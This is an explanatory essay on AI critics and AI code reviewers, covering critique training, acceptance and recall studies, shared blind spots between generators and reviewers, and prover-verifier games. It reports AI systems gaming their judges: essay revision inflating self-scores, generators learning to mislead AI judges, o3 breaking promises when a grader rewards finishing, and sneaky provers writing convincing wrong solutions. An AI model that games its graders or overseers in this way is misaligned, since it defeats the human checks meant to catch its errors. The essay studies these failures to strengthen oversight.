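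The researchers trained the strong model using critique distillation. The strong model writes an answer, the weak model criticises it, and the strong model revises. If the revision is right and the critique is relevant, the critique goes into the training set. The strong model then processes its original answer twice, with and without the critique in its prompt. At each word, training moves the probabilities the model assigns without the critique towards those it assigns with the critique. The model should eventually write as if it had already received the critique.

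Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was at that level when training ended. Accuracy on science was less stable. A smaller pair of models started at 38.2% on 121 held-out questions, peaked at 42.7% after six passes through the data, and finished at 39.3%. The published gains use the peaks, which the researchers identified from scores on the test questions.

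The bigger problem is that the filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is right, which requires knowing the right answer. Jin and colleagues present the method for cases in which reliable labels may not exist, but the filter wouldn't work in those cases. The experiments show that a weak model's comments can be useful training material, but not that they can replace reliable labels.

The most recent work on this idea relies more openly on correct answers. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (October 2026) looks at problems that a model never solves. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't help with these, because every attempt fails and none is better than the rest. In a pilot, a 7-billion-parameter model used a correct solution to criticise its own failed attempts, and training concentrated on the part of each attempt where the critique placed the error. The test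 used four logic puzzles about 16 people who each always lie or always tell the truth. The model had solved none of the puzzles in 64 tries. After ordinary training it solved one by chance, and after training with critiques it solved two of the other three. With four puzzles and one run of each method, this is only weak evidence that critiques can teach a model something new.

### Is reflection in a chain of thought the same skill?

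Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and much of it looks like self-critique. The model proposes an answer, writes that it may be wrong, and checks the working. Developers didn't have to train this separately. According to Jin and colleagues' summary of DeepSeek's 2025 account of its R1 model, reinforcement learning on outcomes alone can produce long reasoning in a strong base model. Because the reward depends on the final answer, a model may learn to check its work if checking helps, but it may also learn to write passages that resemble checking and have no effect on the answer.

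*First Try Matters* (2025) measured how often reflections in a chain of thought change the model's answer. It located the first answer in each chain of thought, then tracked whether the answer changed in the rest of the text. Across eight models, usually fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The first answer accounted for most of the final accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more to correct.

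The figure is low partly because many first answers were already right. The count also leaves out any mistakes the model corrects in its working before it first states an answer. The study is good evidence that models write a lot of text confirming answers they have already reached, but it doesn't show that they never catch their mistakes. It dates from October 2025, and no comparable count for the leading models of late 2026 appears to have been published.

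In an experiment in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters checked arithmetic and algebra solutions, each with one planted error. It often identified the exact step containing the error, but sometimes picked a later one. So even a small model can locate an error when told to look for one. This was easier than real reflection, though, because the model was told there was a mistake and the mistake wasn't its own.

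The *CURE* experiments come closer to answering the question. A model trained with reinforcement learning on right answers, the kind of training said to produce reflection, gained only 0.4 points when it judged its work and tried again. Training on verdicts and hints as well raised the gain to 2.9 points. DeepSeek's proof generator also approved flawed proofs until its training rewarded honest self-assessment. Checking one's work along the way and reliably judging a finished answer probably draw on some of the same knowledge, but a model can learn the first without becoming good at the second. A reasoning model can also drop a bad idea without naming the flaw, while a critique has to describe the flaw well enough for someone else to check.

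## From research critics to commercial code review

Programmers critiqued each other's code long before AI could. To propose a change to a shared program, a programmer opens a pull request, which shows the lines that would change. A colleague reads it, comments on any problems and decides whether to approve the change. Since 2025, AI reviewers have written many of these comments.

Suppose a pull request contains the bug that makes the booking system sell the same seat twice. An AI reviewer might work as follows:

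1. **Gather context.** It reads the changed lines, the author's description and the project's instructions, then looks for other files that use the seat records.
2. **Form a suspicion.** Nothing locks a seat between the check that it is free and the sale, so two customers might both buy it.
3. **Run code.** It writes a short script that makes two purchases at the same moment, and both succeed.
4. **Filter.** It drops complaints that it can't confirm, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity.
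5. **Comment.** It attaches a comment to the line that records the sale, describes the two purchases and perhaps suggests a fix.

In Anthropic's Code Review, several agents read a code change in parallel, each looking for a different type of problem. A separate step then checks their findings against how the code behaves, according to Anthropic's help page. Even reviewers that can run code mostly read and search it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%.

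### What had to change after CriticGPT

The best-documented link between critique research and a commercial code reviewer is at OpenAI. Maja Trębacz worked on CriticGPT and later on the reviewer in Codex, the company's coding agent. In their December 2025 account of that reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues say CriticGPT shaped their methods.

CriticGPT was trained mainly on bugs that contractors had planted, and it usually read about a page of code. But a pull request can break something in a file it doesn't change. Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code, so they were fast but couldn't detect such problems. When the Codex team let GPT-5 search the whole repository (all the project's files) and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further.

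The team also made a different trade-off from CriticGPT's developers, who had accepted some extra nitpicks and invented bugs in return for more complete critiques. Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because developers can stop using a reviewer they find slow or noisy. OpenAI, by contrast, paid contractors to read CriticGPT's critiques.

OpenAI still wants high recall when it trains models to write code. The automatic checks in that training can be oversensitive and can use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the code's author intended. The team therefore treats the deployed reviewer as a separate training task, and warns that using one checker for both jobs could make it worse at each.

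### When a comment is worth making

The Codex team wants the reviewer to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment would save the developer an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The values in minutes are:

| Chance that the comment is correct | Calculation | Value |
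|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 | +41 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 60 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 | −8 |

The reviewer should post the first comment and drop the second. With these costs, a comment is worth posting if it is more than about 21% likely to be correct.

The threshold falls when more is at stake. If the bug would waste ten hours instead of one, even the 10% suspicion is worth 46 minutes. But the team says that a correct comment about a typo in a personal research notebook may not be worth reading. Developers can therefore adjust the balance with written instructions for each project.

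The time it takes to check a comment matters just as much. Trębacz once needed an hour to find out that one of the reviewer's comments was right. If checking took that long, a developer would lose 14 minutes on the 80% comment in the example. A comment that includes a test the developer can run is worth more than a vague one, even if both are equally likely to be correct.

The formula is hard to apply because the reviewer has to estimate its own chance of being right and the damage a bug would do. OpenAI has published some evidence of how well the reviewer works. As of October 2025, it handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, often with help from Codex. Over 80% of reactions to comments were positive, although reacting is optional and the developers who do may not be typical.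 The team also reports that fewer merged pull requests needed bug fixes later, but gives no figure.

### Where the other products came from

Anthropic introduced Code Review in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that many pull requests were getting a quick skim. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using the system internally. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate may be higher because an engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it.

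In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer fixed it and said they wouldn't have caught it alone. Critique researchers hoped to help people find this kind of flaw, which is easy to miss but obvious once somebody points it out. Anthropic had published *Constitutional AI*, which included a critique-and-revise step, in 2022, but its announcement of Code Review doesn't connect the two. It presents Code Review as an addition to Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

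Bugbot, from the code-editor company Cursor, also seems to come from work on coding agents. *Building a better Bugbot*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes how the team tried different models, prompts and ways of combining them in an early prototype until its engineers trusted the comments. Cursor now runs Bugbot on Composer 2.5, one of its own models. GitHub's Copilot likewise began as a tool for writing code and added reviews later. Neither tool has a documented link to critique research comparable to Codex's link to CriticGPT.

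Meta's RADAR has older roots. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, relate it to defect prediction, which estimates how likely a change is to cause trouble, and to static analysis, which looks for problems in code without running it. RADAR handles a change in stages:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and sources of changes that Meta hasn't approved.
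2. A risk model ranks the change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, such as an outage.
3. A language model reads the code and sorts the edits into safe types, such as deleting unused code, and risky ones, such as a possible security hole.
4. If the language model finds no risk, reports confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and the other automatic checks pass, the change can join Meta's code without a person reading it.

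The language model also writes comments for developers, but RADAR's main output is a verdict, which makes it closer to a discriminator than a critic. It has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. Much of that difference probably comes from the selection, since RADAR is designed to take changes that already look safe. (The paper also says that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, because a reduction of 100% would leave no time at all.)

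### How often developers act on the comments

Companies often judge reviewers by how many of their comments developers act on. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* compares Cursor's reviewer with competitors on public projects, using a language model to decide whether the code's author had dealt with each comment before merging. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) makes an independent comparison using 54,713 comments on Python projects, and counts a comment as resolved if somebody had marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub.

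| Reviewer | Addressed before merging, according to Cursor | Marked as resolved, according to Cynthia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% |

Cursor's method puts Bugbot far ahead, while the independent study puts Copilot first. Neither ranking is a good guide to which reviewer finds more bugs, because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code, and some comments are easier to accept than others. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned code that worked incorrectly or was missing functionality, compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex. Many of Copilot's resolved comments suggested better documentation or another way to write the code.

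Other studies find much lower acceptance. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, a dedicated AI reviewer, and developers' responses to them. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared code suggestions from AI and human reviewers in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. The adopted AI suggestions also added more code and complexity than the adopted human ones.

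A code review comment can be right even if it is never marked as resolved. Cynthia's team read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that in 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer said the code was deliberate, and in 67 the comment was wrong. The team read only comments that somebody had answered, so the proportions may not hold for unanswered ones. Zhao writes that 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported in 2025 had been resolved by the time of merging, "indicating the rest were false positives", but that doesn't follow, because some of the unresolved reports may have been correct.

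The mistake matters more when a company uses acceptance to improve its reviewer. Bugbot turns developers' reactions and replies into rules for future reviews. If developers wrongly dismiss a type of bug, Bugbot could learn to stop reporting it, much as a reward model learns not to penalize flaws that its raters miss. Bugbot also learns from human reviewers' comments about bugs it missed, which may correct some of these errors, but only for bugs that people notice.

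### How many bugs the reviewers catch

To measure recall, researchers need pull requests with known bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known bugs in Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful.

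The best systems in that test used an adaptation of Reflexion to critique and revise their own reviews. This improved detection for all four models, although the gain for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be due to chance.

Yang's team, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, obtained better results with newer models. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and let each AI reviewer explore and run the code. They counted a bug as caught if it appeared among the reviewer's five most severe findings. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. Overall, it caught 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

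The 64.2% figure is the most relevant to oversight because the bugs it covers had escaped human review, and the reviewer wasn't told there was one to find. In CriticGPT's main tests, by contrast, a person had either planted the bug or already caught it. People also miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes the reviewers approved.

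However, the benchmark didn't penalise false alarms, and it could include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, partly because more of the bugs in that code depended on knowledge of the wider project. In some failures, the reviewer relied on a misleading description or comment by the code's author.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a competing tool, also measured precision. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max found 23% to 29% of the known problems, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. Codex's comments matched 28% of the time, as one would expect from a reviewer designed to comment only when it is fairly sure, but this caution meant it found only 5% of the problems. The true precision of both may be higher, because comments about real problems missing from the list counted as wrong.

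### Is a person still being helped?

An AI reviewer that catches more bugs doesn't necessarily make the people who use it better at judging code. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional severe ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. In the 2022 summary experiment, too, most of the extra critiques were about minor flaws.

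Workplaces may use AI reviews to replace human attention, a use that controlled experiments don't usually test. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. After ten months, output per developer had nearly doubled. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

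| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without comment throughout the study. The average reviewer's load doubled, and most of the extra work was these silent approvals.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the company saw no sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses unnoticed bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company with generous AI budgets and many new projects. GitHub data on agent-written code are less reassuring. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged pull requests from AI agents needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate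 for pull requests from people.

An author who reads a comment may still pass the work to an agent. Bugbot's Autofix feature sends Bugbot's findings to agents that write the fixes. Plushcap's *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix*, a summary of a Cursor post, says over 35% of these fixes end up in the pull request. Some developers in Cynthia's study replied to a comment by telling the agent to fix the problem itself.

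An agent that applies critiques does what self-correction research studied, with a person checking the result. That person may still benefit from receiving code with fewer bugs, but they get less help judging it. If the critique was false, they have to notice an unnecessary change in the code, which is harder than rejecting a complaint they can read. If the review happens early enough, they may never see the critique. OpenAI and Cursor (2026) both let developers run a review before they open a pull request, so a colleague who later reads the code may not know which mistakes the agent made.

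AI also reviews code changes that AI wrote. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. About 249,000 of them, or 8.8%, received an AI review, and in more than four-fifths of those cases the same product had written and reviewed the code. The study counted only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed these pull requests too. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of pull requests from AI agents, reports that projects merged 45.2% of those with comments only from bots and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. Maintainers may not bother to review pull requests they don't want, so this difference doesn't show that human review improved the code.

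How much people still contribute depends on who makes the final decision. Anthropic's Code Review leaves approval to people. RADAR can approve a change by itself, and the company in He's study had begun approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee of safety. By Yang's figures, the best AI reviewer would miss about a third of the bugs that get past people.

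Automatic approval also loses information when the critique is more accurate than the verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested models from the Claude 5.5 family on plausible but incorrect patches. At one setting, the Haiku model approved 28 of these patches, even though 16 of its reviews of them identified the defect. The model may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task didn't require. A developer who read the review could have rejected the patch, but a system that used only the verdict would have accepted it.

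## Does a model trained to critique itself become a worse check?

When an AI agent's pull request gets an AI review, the same product has usually written both. If developers have also trained the generator to correct its own work, the reviewer may be looking for errors that the generator has already looked for. The worry that this weakens the review combines three claims:

1. A model that critiques its own answers removes the errors it can see before anyone else looks, so the errors that remain are the ones it misses.
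2. A critic that shares weights or training data with the generator also shares its blind spots.
3. Training a generator against a critic teaches it to satisfy the critic, whether or not its answers get better.

The claim about satisfying the critic has the most direct evidence, which comes from experiments that train models against AI judges. The evidence on shared blind spots is substantial but mostly correlational. The claim about leftover errors rests largely on inference, because no published experiment seems to isolate it.

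### The errors that self-critique leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. It learns to critique its answers before submitting them, and fixes 80 of the errors. If the same model then reviews the submitted answers and makes the same judgments, it will report none of the remaining 20. The share of errors it catches in submitted answers has dropped from 80% to zero, although it is no worse at finding errors. A different critic that also catches 80% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the first model's, would find about 16 of the 20.

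The user is still better off than with no critique, because 98% of the answers are right instead of 90%. But someone who counts the same check twice, believing that the final review still catches 80% of the remaining errors, will think that only 0.4% of the answers are wrong when 2% are. Real models vary from one attempt to the next, so a second review would catch some errors, but probably a much smaller share than it catches in other people's work.

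Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closest to testing this. They had 37 open models solve problems from nine sets and judge one another's solutions as well as their own. Like Song and colleagues, they measured how much accuracy rises when a user keeps only the answers a verifier approves.

Models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's original solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families. This fits the idea that models which check as they go leave fewer errors for a second check to find. But the families differ in many other ways, and a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

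Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after training that teaches them to reason. After this training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging themselves. But they became better at judging answers from other model families, so they evidently hadn't become worse at checking in general.

This could mean that training removed the easy errors or that it made the models more likely to accept their own way of reasoning. The Qwen3 models had also become much more accurate, which left fewer wrong answers to filter out, and the training rewarded correct answers rather than critiques. A proper test would compare two equally accurate copies of a model, only one of which had been trained to critique itself, and count how many of its own remaining errors each one found.

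### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Shared blind spots matter even if the generator has never reviewed its own work. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and somebody fixes every error the critic reports. A critic that misses 20% of errors leaves 2% of the answers wrong. A critic that shares the generator's blind spots and misses 70% leaves 7% wrong. Both critics might do equally well on a benchmark made of other models' mistakes.

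To measure this overlap, researchers have to allow for coincidence. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

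They then had nine models judge written answers to 8,707 hard questions without giving them an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

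A critic from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even among models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In one of its datasets, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

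These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. To show that similarity causes leniency, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Still, Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured similarity from the text of the solutions. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose answers resembled their own.

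### Favouritism and ignorance

Researchers have also studied whether models prefer their own answers, a bias called self-preference. Much of the reported bias may instead come from a lack of knowledge, since a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations with a control. They took cases in which a judge compared its own inferior answer with a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer from another model and ran the comparison again. They counted only the extra support the judge gave its own answer, compared with the substitute, as self-preference.

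Only 10.4% of the bias in earlier experiments remained after this control. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own wrong maths answers a 32.9% chance of being the better ones, and gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Some real favouritism persisted, especially in larger models. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance, 23.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

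This is reassuring about favouritism but not about oversight, because the control removes cases in which a judge can't recognise an error in anyone's answer. Those cases are the blind spots that a critic shares with its generator. A model that believes something false will approve it in its own work and in everyone else's.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't stop a model from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Something in the text itself seems to cause the rest. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges favour their own text because it is predictable to them, and found that this didn't explain the bias, most clearly on programming problems.

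*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list. When the sets had no names on them, the judges no longer favoured their own. But they gave a set higher scores when it was labelled as their own work and lower scores when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding names is therefore worthwhile because they can bias a judge, but the text can bias it too.

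### Errors in the model's own turn

A model may also know that something is wrong and still not correct it in its own answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message claims that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply already contains that claim, and the model continues from there. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui defines the blind spot as

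1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate drops when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot.

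When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, this blind spot fell from 97% to 35% on school maths. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. These results suggest that learning to correct errors does not always make a model a worse check on itself.

However, Tsui had planted these errors. When models had made the mistakes themselves and left them uncorrected, moving the mistakes to the user's message led the models to correct only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Asking for a critique in a new conversation may therefore help a model correct only a few of its own errors. The models may not have known enough to correct the rest.

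### The case for a critic that shares the generator's knowledge

A critic that shares the generator's weights also shares its knowledge, which is why Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both jobs. An outside critic misses different errors, but it may also miss more. In the example above, if the shared critic misses 30% of errors, it leaves 3% of answers wrong, while a weaker outside critic that misses 50% leaves 5%, so the shared critic is the better choice. In the 2022 study, the shared critic also kept pace with the generator as the model got larger.

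*VeriHarness* (2026) also describes several advantages that a critic can have over a generator with the same weights. The critic can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, focus on one claim, look up a source relevant to it, and follow a list of checks drawn from past failures. For example, a model writing a whole booking system might miss a bug that lets two customers buy the same seat, but the same model might find it at once if it only has to look for that kind of clash. These advantages help most with oversights, but they help less with a false belief that appears in every attempt unless the critic looks for outside evidence.

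A developer can use both critics. If the generator's own critic has left 3% of the answers wrong, running it again may catch few of the remaining errors. The weaker outside critic would cut the 3% to 1.5% if the errors it misses are unrelated to those the first critic misses. Lu and colleagues likewise recommend verifiers that differ from the solver, and advise against using strong reasoning models to verify their own answers.

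### Learning to satisfy the critic

Even without training, repeated revision can push an answer towards what the critic likes. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays, starting with 23 written by people. The judge commented on each essay and scored it out of 10, the author rewrote it, and the cycle repeated five times. Three people with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same criteria, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

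When GPT-3.5 played both roles, its scores rose well above people's and stayed high, while people's scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the model's and people's scores improved steadily. With GPT-4, the difference was smaller, and people's scores were rising for the later drafts.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. Their results suggest that the shared conversation matters at least as much. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay separately, without seeing earlier drafts, its scores stayed close to those of human raters. The gap between the judge and the human raters was also no longer significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Having the judge score each essay in a new conversation may therefore prevent much of the inflation, though the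 study didn't test a different model as judge.

Training applies much more pressure than five rounds of revision. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set up a controlled version of the problem:

1. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. The researchers treated its scores as the truth.
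2. Smaller models learned to predict those scores. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.
3. The small judges' scores served as the reward for training other models.
4. The large judge scored the answers those models wrote.

When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the small judge's scores kept rising while the large judge's scores began to fall. This is direct evidence that a generator can learn to satisfy its judge at the expense of quality, at least as a better judge measures it. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge's scores rose too, but this was because the generators had learned to write answers that misled AI judges, including one not used in the experiment's training.

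Before this training began, both kinds of small judge agreed with the large one to a similar degree. A critic's score on a fixed benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a generator trains against it. But these judges gave scores, not critiques, and no person had to accept their reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* also trained its proof generator against a model's scores, and human experts rated the resulting proofs highly, so this kind of training doesn't always produce bad results.

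A model might also learn a more general habit of doing whatever it thinks the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Good behaviour usually pleases both, so the researchers had to create a conflict between what the grader and the developer want. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

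| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. On average, the researchers found a similar trend for trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The grader was an automatic scorer of programs, and nobody trained the model against critiques. But it is reasonable to infer that a generator trained against a critic would develop the same habit, because the critic's approval would play the same part in training.

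### Codex reviewing Codex

OpenAI has published some evidence from a code reviewer in daily use. The reviewer is the same underlying model as the code generator, given a different task, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get past its own checks. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

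The team concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both and that oversight hasn't meaningfully weakened, but acknowledges that there is "no clean direct measurement" of this. The 7-point difference is hard to interpret because the comments on Codex's code may be less accurate, or people may care less about fixing code they didn't write. More importantly, both percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, so a bug that Codex can't see, and therefore doesn't comment on, can't lower either figure.

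The team also tested how well the reviewer finds known problems in OpenAI's code with different amounts of thinking time. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation it took to write the code. It found more of the known problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when the team cut its thinking time.

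One would expect that if a model's errors are harder for the same model to see, although Codex may also have been working on different kinds of tasks. The test probably understates any shared blind spot, because it includes only problems that an earlier AI reviewer found and people confirmed, which leaves out bugs that both generations of reviewer miss. A better test would have people inspect a random sample of changes that received no comments, and compare how many bugs remain in Codex's code and in human-written code. These figures date from December 2025, and the models have changed since.

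### Keeping the reviewer out of training

Another reason the Codex team trained its reviewer separately from the reward models is that a generator trained too heavily to score well with a reward model may start to write overcautious or stylised code, which makes later review less useful. Separate training also means that the generator is never rewarded for passing the review that people rely on, so it has no direct chance to learn that reviewer's weaknesses.

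Separate training mainly addresses the problem of a generator learning to satisfy its critic. The Codex reviewer and generator still start from the same model, so training them separately can't be expected to remove the blind spots they share. The generator may also learn to satisfy the reviewer by training against a different judge, since the models in Liu's experiment learned to satisfy one judge and then did well with others. The Codex team hasn't published a comparison with a reviewer that also supplied the training reward, so the benefit of separation is still an inference.

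### Prover-verifier games

Another remedy is to train the checker on answers designed to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school maths problems whose answers they knew. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be right. The verifier is therefore a discriminator and not a critic. Each round works as follows:

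1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions until it scores the right ones higher.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and a fresh verifier and prover start the next round.

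The aim is a verifier that is hard to fool and a helpful prover whose solutions are easy to check. The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get right answers, people found its solutions harder to judge. Over the rounds of the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were right.

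The results depended on the verifier's size, which is relevant to whether a model should check itself. The game worked when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. The game also failed when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions.

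The game makes answers easier to check, but fewer of them are right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner's prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models, a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. During training, the translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing.

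In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver got 57.0% of school maths problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, while their version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. Some of that difference may have arisen because the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better organised over the rounds, but they didn't test whether people could check them more accurately.
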